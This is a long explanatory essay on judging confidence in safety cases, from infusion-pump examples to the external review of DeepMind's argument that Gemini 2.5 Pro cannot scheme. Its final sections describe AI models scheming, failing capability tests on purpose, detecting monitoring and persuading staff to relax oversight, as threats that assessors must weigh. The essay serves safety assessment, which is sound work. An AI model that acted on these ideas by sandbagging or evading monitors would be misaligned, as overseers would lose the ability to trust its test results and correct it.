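Graydon and Holloway also report a more dramatic result for the technique by Ayoub and colleagues: merging hazards cuts the sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure is wrong because the calculation still divides by 21, although only three hazards remain after the merger. Dividing by three gives 0.555, with an uncertainty of 0.075. The technique is therefore sensitive to how the hazards are grouped, but the argument would probably still count as acceptable, whereas Graydon and Holloway say it would not.

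### Other implausible results

Cyra and Górski's method, which multiplies the beliefs in necessary premises, had the opposite problem. Graydon and Holloway gave it 20 hazards, with "high" confidence that three were controlled and "very high" confidence or certainty that the other 17 were. The method returned "very low confidence" that the system was safe.

Some counterexamples applied to only one technique. A Bayesian network from the SERENE project represented how often failures happen separately from how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway described two systems with the same set of failure frequencies and severities. The most severe failure was among the rarest in the first system but the most frequent in the second, which made the second system's total risk about a million times greater. The network would give the same result for both. In another network, by Zhao and colleagues, reducing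 confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

The counterexample for the technique by Nair and colleagues concerns its questionnaire rather than its arithmetic. One question is whether there is information about the competence of the people who compiled the hazard list. If two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence compiled it, the answer is "absolutely", and the list can get the highest trustworthiness rating. Rewording the question would deal with this counterexample, but dealing with the one for the SERENE network would require changing the network's structure.

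### What the mathematics guarantees

Graydon and Holloway object to papers that treat a respectable theory as evidence for a particular use of it. One paper, for example, recommends Bayesian networks because they have "a sound mathematical background". Graydon and Holloway do not claim that probability theory or Dempster–Shafer theory is wrong. The mathematics ensures that the results follow from the inputs and the structure of the network, but the inputs may be guesses and the structure may not fit the argument.

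Nair and colleagues make a more specific appeal. Their technique combines ratings by a procedure called evidential reasoning, which has four desirable properties:

- If no premise has any belief in a grade, such as "High", neither does the conclusion.
- If all the premises have the same grade, so does the conclusion.
- If the premises are fully rated using only certain grades, so is the conclusion.
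- If a premise's rating leaves some belief unassigned, so does the conclusion's.

Other rules have these properties too but give different results. Suppose a conclusion has three equally weighted premises, two rated "High" and one "Low". Simple averaging assigns 67 per cent of the belief to "High", while evidential reasoning assigns 71 per cent. Both rules have all four properties, so the properties cannot show which result is better, or whether either is right. (Graydon and Holloway also suggest taking the smaller of two beliefs in each grade, but that rule lacks the third property. If one premise were "High" and the other "Low", the conclusion would have no grade at all.)

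### Limits on a claim that needs every sub-claim

Probability theory does limit how confident anyone can consistently be in a claim that needs all its sub-claims. If the sub-claims have probabilities *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the probability that all of them are true lies between the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ).

The upper bound is the probability of the weakest sub-claim, because the sub-claims cannot all be true more often than that one is. The lower bound is for the worst case, where no two sub-claims are ever false together and the doubts about them add up. With two sub-claims at 0.9 and 0.8, the doubts are 0.1 and 0.2, so the bounds are 0.7 and 0.8. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that both are true is the product of their probabilities, 0.72.

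For the pump with one uncontrolled hazard, the lower bound is max(0, 20 − 20) = 0 and the upper bound is also 0. The only consistent answer is therefore zero, whereas averaging gives 95 per cent.

Realistic figures often give wide bounds. If each of the 21 hazards is controlled with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are controlled could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.34, but this is correct only if the hazards are independent.

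### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, present a method that draws on Fréchet bounds. They argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it, and repeat this in a 2026 revision. Assurance 2.0 is their framework for writing and reviewing safety cases. They used to recommend the product or the lower bound above, but no longer do so for general use, because the results near the top of an argument were always very low and largely ignored its structure. The formula now depends on how the sub-claims support the claim above them:

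- **Different evidence for the same claim.** If tests give 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90 per cent, the doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. If the evidence may overlap heavily, the cautious answer is the higher of the two figures, which is another Fréchet bound.
- **Steps that build on one another.** In one of their examples, an AI developer has to detect a cyber attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline. The probabilities are 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, so the answer is their product, about 0.22.
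- **Separate hazards, components or operating conditions.** The method takes an average, weighted by each part's share of the risk.

The pump's hazards are separate, so if they carry equal risk, this method also gives 95 per cent. But assessors would reject the pump at the uncontrolled hazard, before calculating anything. They first look for defeaters and decide whether every claim is true and the reasoning sound, and they calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. This is a sensible way to run a review, but it relies on human judgement to find the hazard, and the formula alone would still fail the test.

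Assessors could accept a less extreme case. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) points out that a "true" claim in Assurance 2.0 need only be reasonable or plausible. Suppose assessors accept the claim about the last hazard but are only 60 per cent confident in it, and are certain about the other 20. The average is 98 per cent, although the probability that all 21 hazards are under control is at most 60 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to draw attention to weak claims like this one. That would work for someone who looks at all 21 numbers, but a manager who sees only the final score would miss the weak claim.

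The average is the right calculation for a different question. If a pump will go to one of three hospital wards, and we know how likely it is to go to each one and how likely it is to be safe there, the weighted average is the probability that it will be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby treat hazards the way this example treats wards, as separate parts of a space of possible situations. But a top claim that all the hazards are under control is true only if every sub-claim is true, so the upper bound applies.

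They call the problem of dividing hazards contrived, and they have a better answer to it. In their version, two equally weighted sub-claims with 95 and 50 per cent confidence average 72.5 per cent. Splitting the first into ten, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They reply that arguments usually divide naturally, and that confidence in the smaller parts would change. A simpler solution, using their weights, is to have the ten parts share the original sub-claim's half of the risk, which keeps the average at 72.5 per cent.

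The right formula still depends on the assessor's understanding of the argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's table, sub-claims with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence give an overall confidence of between 55 and 99.7 per cent, depending on the formula. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used Assurance 2.0 partly because it offered a promising way to meet the NASA objections, but also reported Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier view that the values mean little in absolute terms and are useful only for comparisons. If so, a regulator should not compare the final number with a fixed threshold such as 0.95.

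### What passing the test proves

An earlier reply, *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021), used the counterexamples as tests. It presents a Bayesian network that calculates the lowest reasonable belief in a top claim, assuming every premise is necessary. With 20 hazards, the calculated belief was 0.56, and it fell to 0.057 when evidence about one hazard was missing. Nešić and colleagues say the results on all the tests strongly indicate that the calculation is sound.

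This conclusion is too strong, because very different methods can pass the same tests. One rule takes the confidence of the weakest sub-claim, and another multiplies the confidences of all the sub-claims. Both give zero for the pump with an uncontrolled hazard. But suppose two other pumps each have 21 hazards. For pump A, confidence is 80 per cent for one hazard and 99 per cent for the other 20. For pump B, it is 90 per cent for every hazard.

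| Rule | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakest sub-claim** | 80% | 90% |
| **Product** | 65% | 11% |
| **Fréchet bounds** | 60% to 80% | 0% to 90% |

The first rule ranks pump B above pump A, and the second does the reverse. Which rule is right depends on where the doubts come from. If all the doubts about pump B come from one possible fault in the test equipment, then either all of them are justified or none are, and 90 per cent is about right. If the doubts are unrelated, 11 per cent is about right. The Fréchet bounds allow for both possibilities, so they can't rank the pumps.

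Nešić and colleagues also knew the counterexamples when they designed their network, as Bloomfield and Rushby did with their method. Passing a test known in advance is weaker evidence than passing a new one. Some of the network's results also depended on how Nešić and colleagues translated words into numbers. In one test, most of the hazards were controlled with "very high" confidence. They set this at 0.99, which gave a belief in safety of 0.6. Setting it at 0.95 would have given about 0.35.

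Even the "obvious" verdicts are a matter of opinion. For a system with about 20 hazards, each controlled fairly well but not certainly, Graydon and Holloway thought an overall confidence of about 0.8 was "not implausible". Nešić and colleagues called it unrealistic, because many small doubts should add up. People are more likely to agree about extreme cases, such as an uncontrolled hazard, but those cases are the least useful for choosing between good methods.

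Avoiding numbers doesn't solve the problem. Hafver and colleagues propose calling each claim true, false or uncertain, so that one uncertain claim can make the top claim uncertain. This prevents good evidence from hiding a gap. They argue that nobody should accept an argument while any uncertainty remains. But the method doesn't show which of two safety cases is stronger if both contain an uncertain claim. They had not yet tested the method on real cases.

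### Should experts face the same test?

Researchers seldom test holistic judgement with counterexamples, and a direct comparison would be unfair to formulas. The flaws in the examples are obvious to people, so a careful person who reads a one-page version will almost certainly pass the test. In practice, the uncontrolled hazard may be on one of several hundred pages, where a reviewer may never notice it. Journal reviewers missed most of the errors that researchers planted in much shorter papers. An averaging formula includes the hazard but gives it too little weight. That fault is easier to find than a reviewer's oversight, because anybody can change an input and repeat the calculation.

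A fairer experiment would put Graydon and Holloway's variants into full-length safety cases and assign them to reviewers at random. Some reviewers would see ten hazards and others would see the same hazards merged into two. If the second group was much less confident, holistic judgement would have the same fault as Yamamoto's formula.

Graydon and Holloway place the burden of proof on those who propose a technique. That is reasonable when someone wants to use a number to decide whether a pump goes on sale. The long use of expert review does not show that it works, so its defenders should accept the same burden. Grove and Meehl would put the burden on anyone who expects experts to do better than a formula. But a regulator has to decide while the evidence is missing, and replacing the current method with one known to accept uncontrolled hazards would be hard to defend. Less evidence is needed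 to use a formula alongside expert review, for example to find weak claims that deserve another look. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their method only as an additional tool.

Another reason to treat numbers more strictly, according to Graydon and Holloway, is that people may trust a precise figure more than an equally uncertain description. Bloomfield and Rushby mention problems with both words and numbers. Decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals. Researchers could test whether people trust numbers more by giving two groups of regulators the same flawed assessment, one in words and the other as a number, and counting how many in each group approve the system.

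## Can accuracy be estimated when the right answers are unknown?

A counterexample shows that a method fails on one argument, but not how often it fails on ordinary ones. Psychologists and statisticians have found ways to estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers, which here would mean knowing which arguments are flawed. They have also found ways to build a sensible formula without measuring its accuracy at all. Each of these approaches relies on an assumption in place of the missing answers.

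### Two batches with different shares of flaws

Suppose a regulator has two batches of safety cases for infusion pumps. Inexperienced companies wrote the first batch, and 60 per cent of those cases have a serious flaw. Experienced companies wrote the second, and 20 per cent of those do. The regulator knows these base rates but not which cases are flawed. A checklist flags 50 per cent of the first batch and 30 per cent of the second.

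Some flags are hits on flawed cases and the rest are false alarms on sound ones. If the base rate is *b*, the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *a*, then

flag rate = *bh* + (1 − *b*)*a* = *a* + *b*(*h* − *a*).

The two batches give two equations:

0.50 = *a* + 0.60(*h* − *a*)
0.30 = *a* + 0.20(*h* − *a*).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.20 = 0.40(*h* − *a*), so *h* − *a* = 0.50. Substituting this into the second equation gives *a* = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so *h* = 0.70. The checklist catches 70 per cent of the flawed cases and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the sound ones.

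In a 1966 article, Dawes and Meehl presented mixed-group validation as a way to validate diagnostic signs "without using criterion groups", meaning groups of people whose true condition is known. The University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists the article.

The answer depends heavily on the base rates. With the same flag rates, different assumptions give these results:

| Assumed base rates | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
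|---|---|---|
| **60% and 20%** | 70% | 20% |
| **70% and 20%** | 62% | 22% |
| **50% and 20%** | 83% | 17% |
| **60% and 30%** | 77% | 10% |
| **40% and 20%** | 110% | 10% |

A hit rate of 110 per cent is impossible, so the regulator would know that something was wrong. The other rows all look believable.

The method also assumes that the checklist is equally accurate on both batches. Suppose beginners make obvious mistakes and experienced companies make subtle ones, so the checklist catches 80 per cent of the flaws in the first batch and 50 per cent in the second, with a false alarm rate of 20 per cent in both. It would flag 56 and 26 per cent of the cases, and the equations would give a hit rate of 86 per cent, which is higher than the true rate in either batch. Researchers could not detect the error from these data. According to *A Description of Mixed Group Validation*, they may be able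 to detect a false assumption only when it is severely wrong.

Even with correct assumptions, the estimates are imprecise. If the regulator drew 100 cases at random for each batch, the 95 per cent interval for the hit rate would run from about 48 to 92 per cent. Knowing which of the 200 cases were flawed would narrow it to about 60 to 80 per cent. Jewsbury and Bowden (2014), in *A Description of Mixed Group Validation*, conclude that the margin of error is always wider than with known groups, and that the method works best when the groups are close to known groups. For safety cases, that would mean one batch in which nearly every case was flawed and another in which hardly any were.

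Mixed-group validation also requires someone to find out the base rate of flawed cases in each batch. A team could audit a random sample from each batch in depth, but it would then know which of the sampled cases were flawed, and it would be simpler to compare the checklist with the audit's verdicts directly. Mixed-group validation would be more useful if companies let auditors publish how many of their safety cases had serious flaws but not which ones. The method cannot be used without such totals, as Goldberg (1970) noted in *Man Versus Model of Man* about clinical settings where nobody knows the base rates.

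### Three reviewers and no answer key

Latent-class models estimate the base rate as well. They use several assessors' verdicts on the same cases, and the "latent class" is the hidden truth about each case, here whether it is flawed or sound. Suppose three reviewers read 1,000 safety cases, and each flags 260 of them:

| Reviewers who flagged the case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| **All three** | 147 |
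| **Two** | 70 |
| **One** | 200 |
| **None** | 583 |

Each pair of reviewers flagged 170 of the same cases. If they had flagged cases at random, a pair would have had only about 68 in common. The model assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent given the truth: once we know whether a case is flawed, one reviewer's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. The truth is then the only thing that can make them agree more often than chance, so the extra agreement measures how well they detect it:

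P(both flag) − P(first flags) × P(second flags) = *b*(1 − *b*)(*h*₁ − *a*₁)(*h*₂ − *a*₂).

Here the left side is 0.170 − 0.068 = 0.102. Solving the full set of equations gives a base rate of 20 per cent, with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent for each reviewer. The right side is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, which is also 0.102.

Three is the smallest number of reviewers whose accuracy can be estimated from their verdicts alone. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and since the shares of the eight must add up to one, the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three hit rates, three false-alarm rates and the base rate. Two reviewers provide only three numbers for five unknowns, while four provide 15 for nine. The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which 80 per cent of the cases are flawed and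 the reviewers mostly flag the sound ones. Researchers rule it out by assuming that reviewers are more likely to flag a flawed case than a sound one.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a "slow but sure" way to calculate the estimates. It also works for verdicts with more than two grades. The calculation can start from the majority verdict on each case. It works out each assessor's error rates as if those verdicts were right, uses the error rates to calculate the probability that each case is flawed, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

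Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied a model of this kind to three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. They estimated that 5.4 per cent of the men had thickening of the lining around the lungs, and that the radiologists detected 76.5, 64.4 and 74.9 per cent of these cases. The estimates are rough because only about 91 of the men would have had the condition. The approximate 95 per cent interval for the second radiologist's detection rate runs from 31 to 98 per cent. A regulator is unlikely to have even 1,692 comparable safety cases that the same three people have reviewed.

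Two assessors are enough to estimate accuracy if both judge the same two batches of cases and the batches have different base rates, even if those rates are unknown. Each batch supplies three numbers, which gives six in total for six unknowns, namely each assessor's hit and false-alarm rates and each batch's base rate. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) used this design for two tuberculosis tests, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of infections. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests had missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent.

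This is a good match, but the 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study, so the check was not fully separate. It also did not cover false alarms. As with mixed-group validation, each test must be equally accurate in both groups. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists this assumption among the design's conditions. Hui and Walter thought independent errors reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests.

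### When the reviewers share a blind spot

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, checked the method on data where the truth was known. Three hearing tests had classified 666 subjects, and a reliable reference test showed which of them had impaired hearing. Pepe and Janes first fitted the model without the reference results.

| | Estimated hit rate | True hit rate | Estimated false-alarm rate | True false-alarm rate |
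|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test 1** | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| **Test 2** | 76% | 63% | 13% | 36% |
| **Test 3** | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |

The tests tended to make the same mistakes, and the model counted their agreement as evidence of accuracy. When all three were positive, the model put the chance of impairment at 99 per cent, but only 63 per cent of those subjects were impaired. When all three were negative, it put the chance at less than 1 per cent, but 23 per cent were impaired.

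Shared errors can also make the wrong person look inaccurate. The second radiologist in the X-ray study looked the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the other two may have made the same mistakes as each other.

For safety arguments, the most worrying shared error is missing a flaw that no reviewer can see. Suppose that another 200 of the 1,000 safety cases are seriously flawed because the maker changed a sensor and did not mention it. The reviewers treat these cases like sound ones and flag 10 per cent of them. There are now 400 flawed cases instead of 200, and each reviewer flags 180 of those with visible flaws and, by accident, 20 of those with hidden flaws. The true hit rate is therefore 50 per cent, but the table of verdicts has not changed, so the model still estimates 90 per cent.

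Adding reviewers would not help, because the verdicts of ten people with this blind spot would still fit the model perfectly. The model's estimate of the reviewers' accuracy is correct only for the flaws they are able to detect.

Other kinds of shared error do show in the data when there are four or more assessors, and researchers can add terms to the model to allow for them. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports simulations in which ignoring shared error usually caused little bias, even when an outside factor moderately affected two tests, and in which an added term worked well when there was bias. Pepe and Janes are much more pessimistic, citing Albert and Dodd, who fitted models with different kinds of shared error to the same data, got very different estimates of accuracy, and typically could not tell which model was right.

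The two views are compatible if shared influences are often weak in medicine. Such influences are probably strong in safety review, where everyone reads documents that the maker chose. Independence would be easier to defend if one assessor read the argument, another repeated the bench tests and a third searched hospital reports for failures. The assessor who repeated the tests might well discover the new sensor.

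### Equal weights

A regulator could instead combine the facts about a safety case in some reasonable way, without estimating accuracy, and accept that nobody can check the result. Dawes defended this approach for judgments with no measurable criterion, using evidence from judgments that did have one.

At the University of Oregon, psychology lecturers rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. Dawes tried to predict the ratings from three facts in the students' applications: their entrance examination score, their undergraduate grades and how selective their college had been. He converted each into standard deviations above or below the average, so that examination scores in the hundreds would not outweigh grades between 3 and 4, and added the three with equal weights. The total correlated 0.48 with the lecturers' ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings.

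That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year and its correlation is based on only 23 of the 111 students. The 95 per cent interval for that correlation is therefore wide, from about −0.24 to 0.56, and includes 0.48. But Dawes found the same pattern in other data. The table shows correlations with the recorded outcome, and the last column gives the results of fitted weights on new cases.

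| Prediction | Human judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or neurosis** | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| **Grades, predicted by Illinois students** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **Grades, predicted by Oregon students** | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **Lecturers' ratings at Oregon** | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

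Equal weights did better than the judges every time. They also did better than fitted weights except in the first row, where the researchers had 861 patients to fit them on. Even random weights did better than the judges, provided each had the right sign, so that good grades always counted in a student's favour. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already argued that random formulas were better than real judges.

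The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rise and fall together. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that "the whole trick" is to know which variables to look at and then how to add.

### A formula that imitates the judge

The "models of the judges" in the table are formulas fitted to a person's verdicts instead of to outcomes, so building one doesn't require knowing the right answers. Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used patients' scores on 11 personality-test scales to judge how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the scores that best reproduced their judgements, then used the formula in the psychologist's place.

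The formula predicted the patients' diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 comparisons. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists 72 per cent of the time. A person may give different answers for the same scores on different days. The formula removes this inconsistency while keeping the person's general policy.

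The average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. Averaging all 29 psychologists' judgements gave a higher correlation, 0.35. Replacing that average with a formula brought no improvement, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The success of random weights suggests that the formulas captured little expertise beyond which way each score pointed.

A regulator could build such a formula from a reviewer's verdicts on fewer than 100 safety cases, if it used about as many factors as Goldberg did. The formula would apply the reviewer's policy consistently, including the mistakes. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that when judges share a misconception about a piece of information, the formula will also give it the wrong weight. For example, a formula fitted to the verdicts of reviewers who ignore batteries would give batteries no weight.

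Goldberg could see that the formulas improved on the psychologists only because he had the patients' diagnoses, and a regulator would have nothing comparable.

### The Denver police bullet

Dawes also describes a public dispute that equal weights settled. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, which they said would better stop an attacker from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that it caused far worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts to support its choice.

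The psychologists Hammond and Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should do from what each bullet does. Policymakers named three goals, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that the experts rated as better at stopping people than the standard bullet and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

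The equal weights may have contributed less than it seems. The new bullet was better than the old one in every respect, so any positive weights would have favoured it. All but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weighting would have chosen one of those eight. The experts' ratings of injury and harm to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so counting both gave about two-thirds of the weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a safety checklist with five questions about document quality would count much the same thing five times.

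The decision shows that people can agree on a formula without agreeing on weights. Dawes reports no comparison of what happened when officers used the old and new bullets, so the decision is not evidence that the formula chose the best one.

### A scored checklist for safety arguments

These results give some support to scoring safety cases by adding up points. A checklist would make reviewers consider the same factors each time and combine them consistently. But nobody has shown that the items on a safety checklist predict anything, and a checklist of poorly chosen items would lead reviewers to repeat the same mistakes.

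Dawes also requires that each factor point the same way whatever the values of the others, so that a higher value always predicts a better result. Testing the sensor that is actually sold probably meets this condition. Alarm sensitivity does not, because a more sensitive alarm helps on a quiet ward but may do harm where nurses already hear so many false alarms that they switch them off, as officials did with the altitude warnings at Guam. Such a factor needs rewording, for example as the share of real dangers to which nurses respond.

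An equally weighted sum can still be accurate when factors affect one another. In one experiment that Dawes describes, the true value of a shape came from multiplying its features in pairs, yet an equally weighted sum of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with that value. But the correlation was measured across many shapes, and a regulator has to worry about the individual cases where the sum is far off.

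Suppose a checklist has 20 items worth one point each. A pump that fails only the item on air bubbles scores 19, while one that fails five items about dates and labels scores 15. To guarantee that a pump with a dangerous bubble sensor ranks below any pump without one, the bubble item would have to be worth more than the other 19 together. It would then be a veto, and calling it one would be clearer. Reviewers could apply a list of vetoes first and score only the cases that pass, but a fatal flaw that nobody put on the list would still get through.

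Critics objected that correlations ignore how much worse some mistakes are than others. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparisons, such as choosing the best students for a fixed number of places, so they need a good ranking. A regulator doesn't have a fixed number of pumps to approve. All the pumps in a batch might be safe enough to sell, or none of them, and a ranking cannot show how many are. The score would be more useful for deciding which safety cases an expert should examine first.

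## What can judgements of frontier AI safety cases be checked against?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have almost no operating history when somebody has to judge their safety cases, and developers often replace them within months. An infusion pump, by contrast, works in much the same way for years, and an engineer can test its air sensor with real bubbles. AI developers also make unusual claims, such as that a model cannot do something dangerous, or that it could but will not.

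A single demonstration refutes the claim that a model cannot do something. If nobody manages one, the claim gains support only to the extent that people tried hard. The claim that a model will not do something is about frequency. Suppose monitors check a million ordinary tasks and find no attempt at sabotage. By the rule of three, the rate could still be 3 in a million, or 300 attempts in 100 million tasks. The rule assumes that the checked tasks resemble the rest, which may be false if the model can detect monitoring.

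Evidence about a popular AI model can build up quickly, because the model completes tasks far faster than a medical pump treats patients. But all those tasks depend on one model and largely on one safety argument, so for validating an assessment method they count as roughly one system, as a thousand aircraft of the same design would.

### Safety cases and outside assessors in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, without structured safety documentation. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. It acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out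 safeguards for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. Claims written this way would be much easier to score later. OpenAI also wants outsiders to assess its safety cases, including whether staff kept to the conditions. Several assessors would take different parts according to their expertise, which is sensible. But if only one assessor examines each part, nobody can measure agreement between assessors, and they may all miss a hazard that falls outside every part.

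OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic has a similar arrangement with METR, a nonprofit. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises METR's team employee-like access and says METR will publish its risk assessments. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company. Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

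Critics doubt that OpenAI's assessors have enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

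Wider access makes assessors less dependent on documents that the developer chose, but it doesn't measure how well they interpret what they see. Their interpretation can also be hard for outsiders to check. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Another team with only the published report could not repeat the assessment to find out whether a second assessor would reach the same judgement.

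### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The fullest public example of outsiders judging a frontier safety case is the 2026 review of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot scheme. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London, each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top claim for them at the start and could comment on a draft near the end.

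DeepMind's argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did badly on tests designed to measure them.

After reading the safety case separately, the reviewers examined its scope and structure together and drew up their own model of the system. They brainstormed ways the system could cause harm and developed four of them. Smaller groups then weighed the evidence and looked for counterexamples. Two members went through the logic of every element and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the system.

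Many of the faults the reviewers found were in the safety case's wording and structure. Its top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the argument covered only harm through scheming during internal use. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide about releasing the model or had written it only as research.

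Other defeaters concerned the reasoning. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could still do harm if its instructions contained the information it needed, and a model with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities, which is a much more demanding claim than that it lacked at least one. If we are 80 per cent confident that a model lacks stealth and 70 per cent confident that it lacks awareness, the probability that it lacks at least one is between 80 and 100 per cent, but the probability that it lacks both is between 50 and 70 per cent.

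The software around a model can also supply some of the abilities the model lacks. Memory can preserve information between sessions, and a program that chains many small steps together can produce a harmful result from steps that each look harmless. The reviewers divided the system into 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. DeepMind's tests covered one of them, the language model.

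The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital placed more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, though this loss was not severe by the reviewers' own threshold. Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate, covert harm. But CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as written, because a disastrous change passed ordinary checks.

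### Why low test scores gave weak support

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. The ratio of those two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence.

Suppose that a model without dangerous stealth fails the tests 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it fails 5 per cent of the time when it tries its best. Failure is then 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely for the harmless model, and someone who started out undecided should become 95 per cent confident that the model is harmless. But suppose half of the dangerous models would fail on purpose. The share of dangerous models that fail is now

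0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525,

and the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.525, or about 1.8. The same person should be only about 64 per cent confident.

These figures are invented. The reviewers declined to give probabilities, because they would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They used five grades instead, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". For both stealth and situational awareness, the results gave moderate confirmation that the model did badly at the kinds of task DeepMind had designed. They gave only weak confirmation that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use, partly because DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best. The two reviewers who did this work found the exercise valuable for thinking about the evidence, but said its results were not directly useful.

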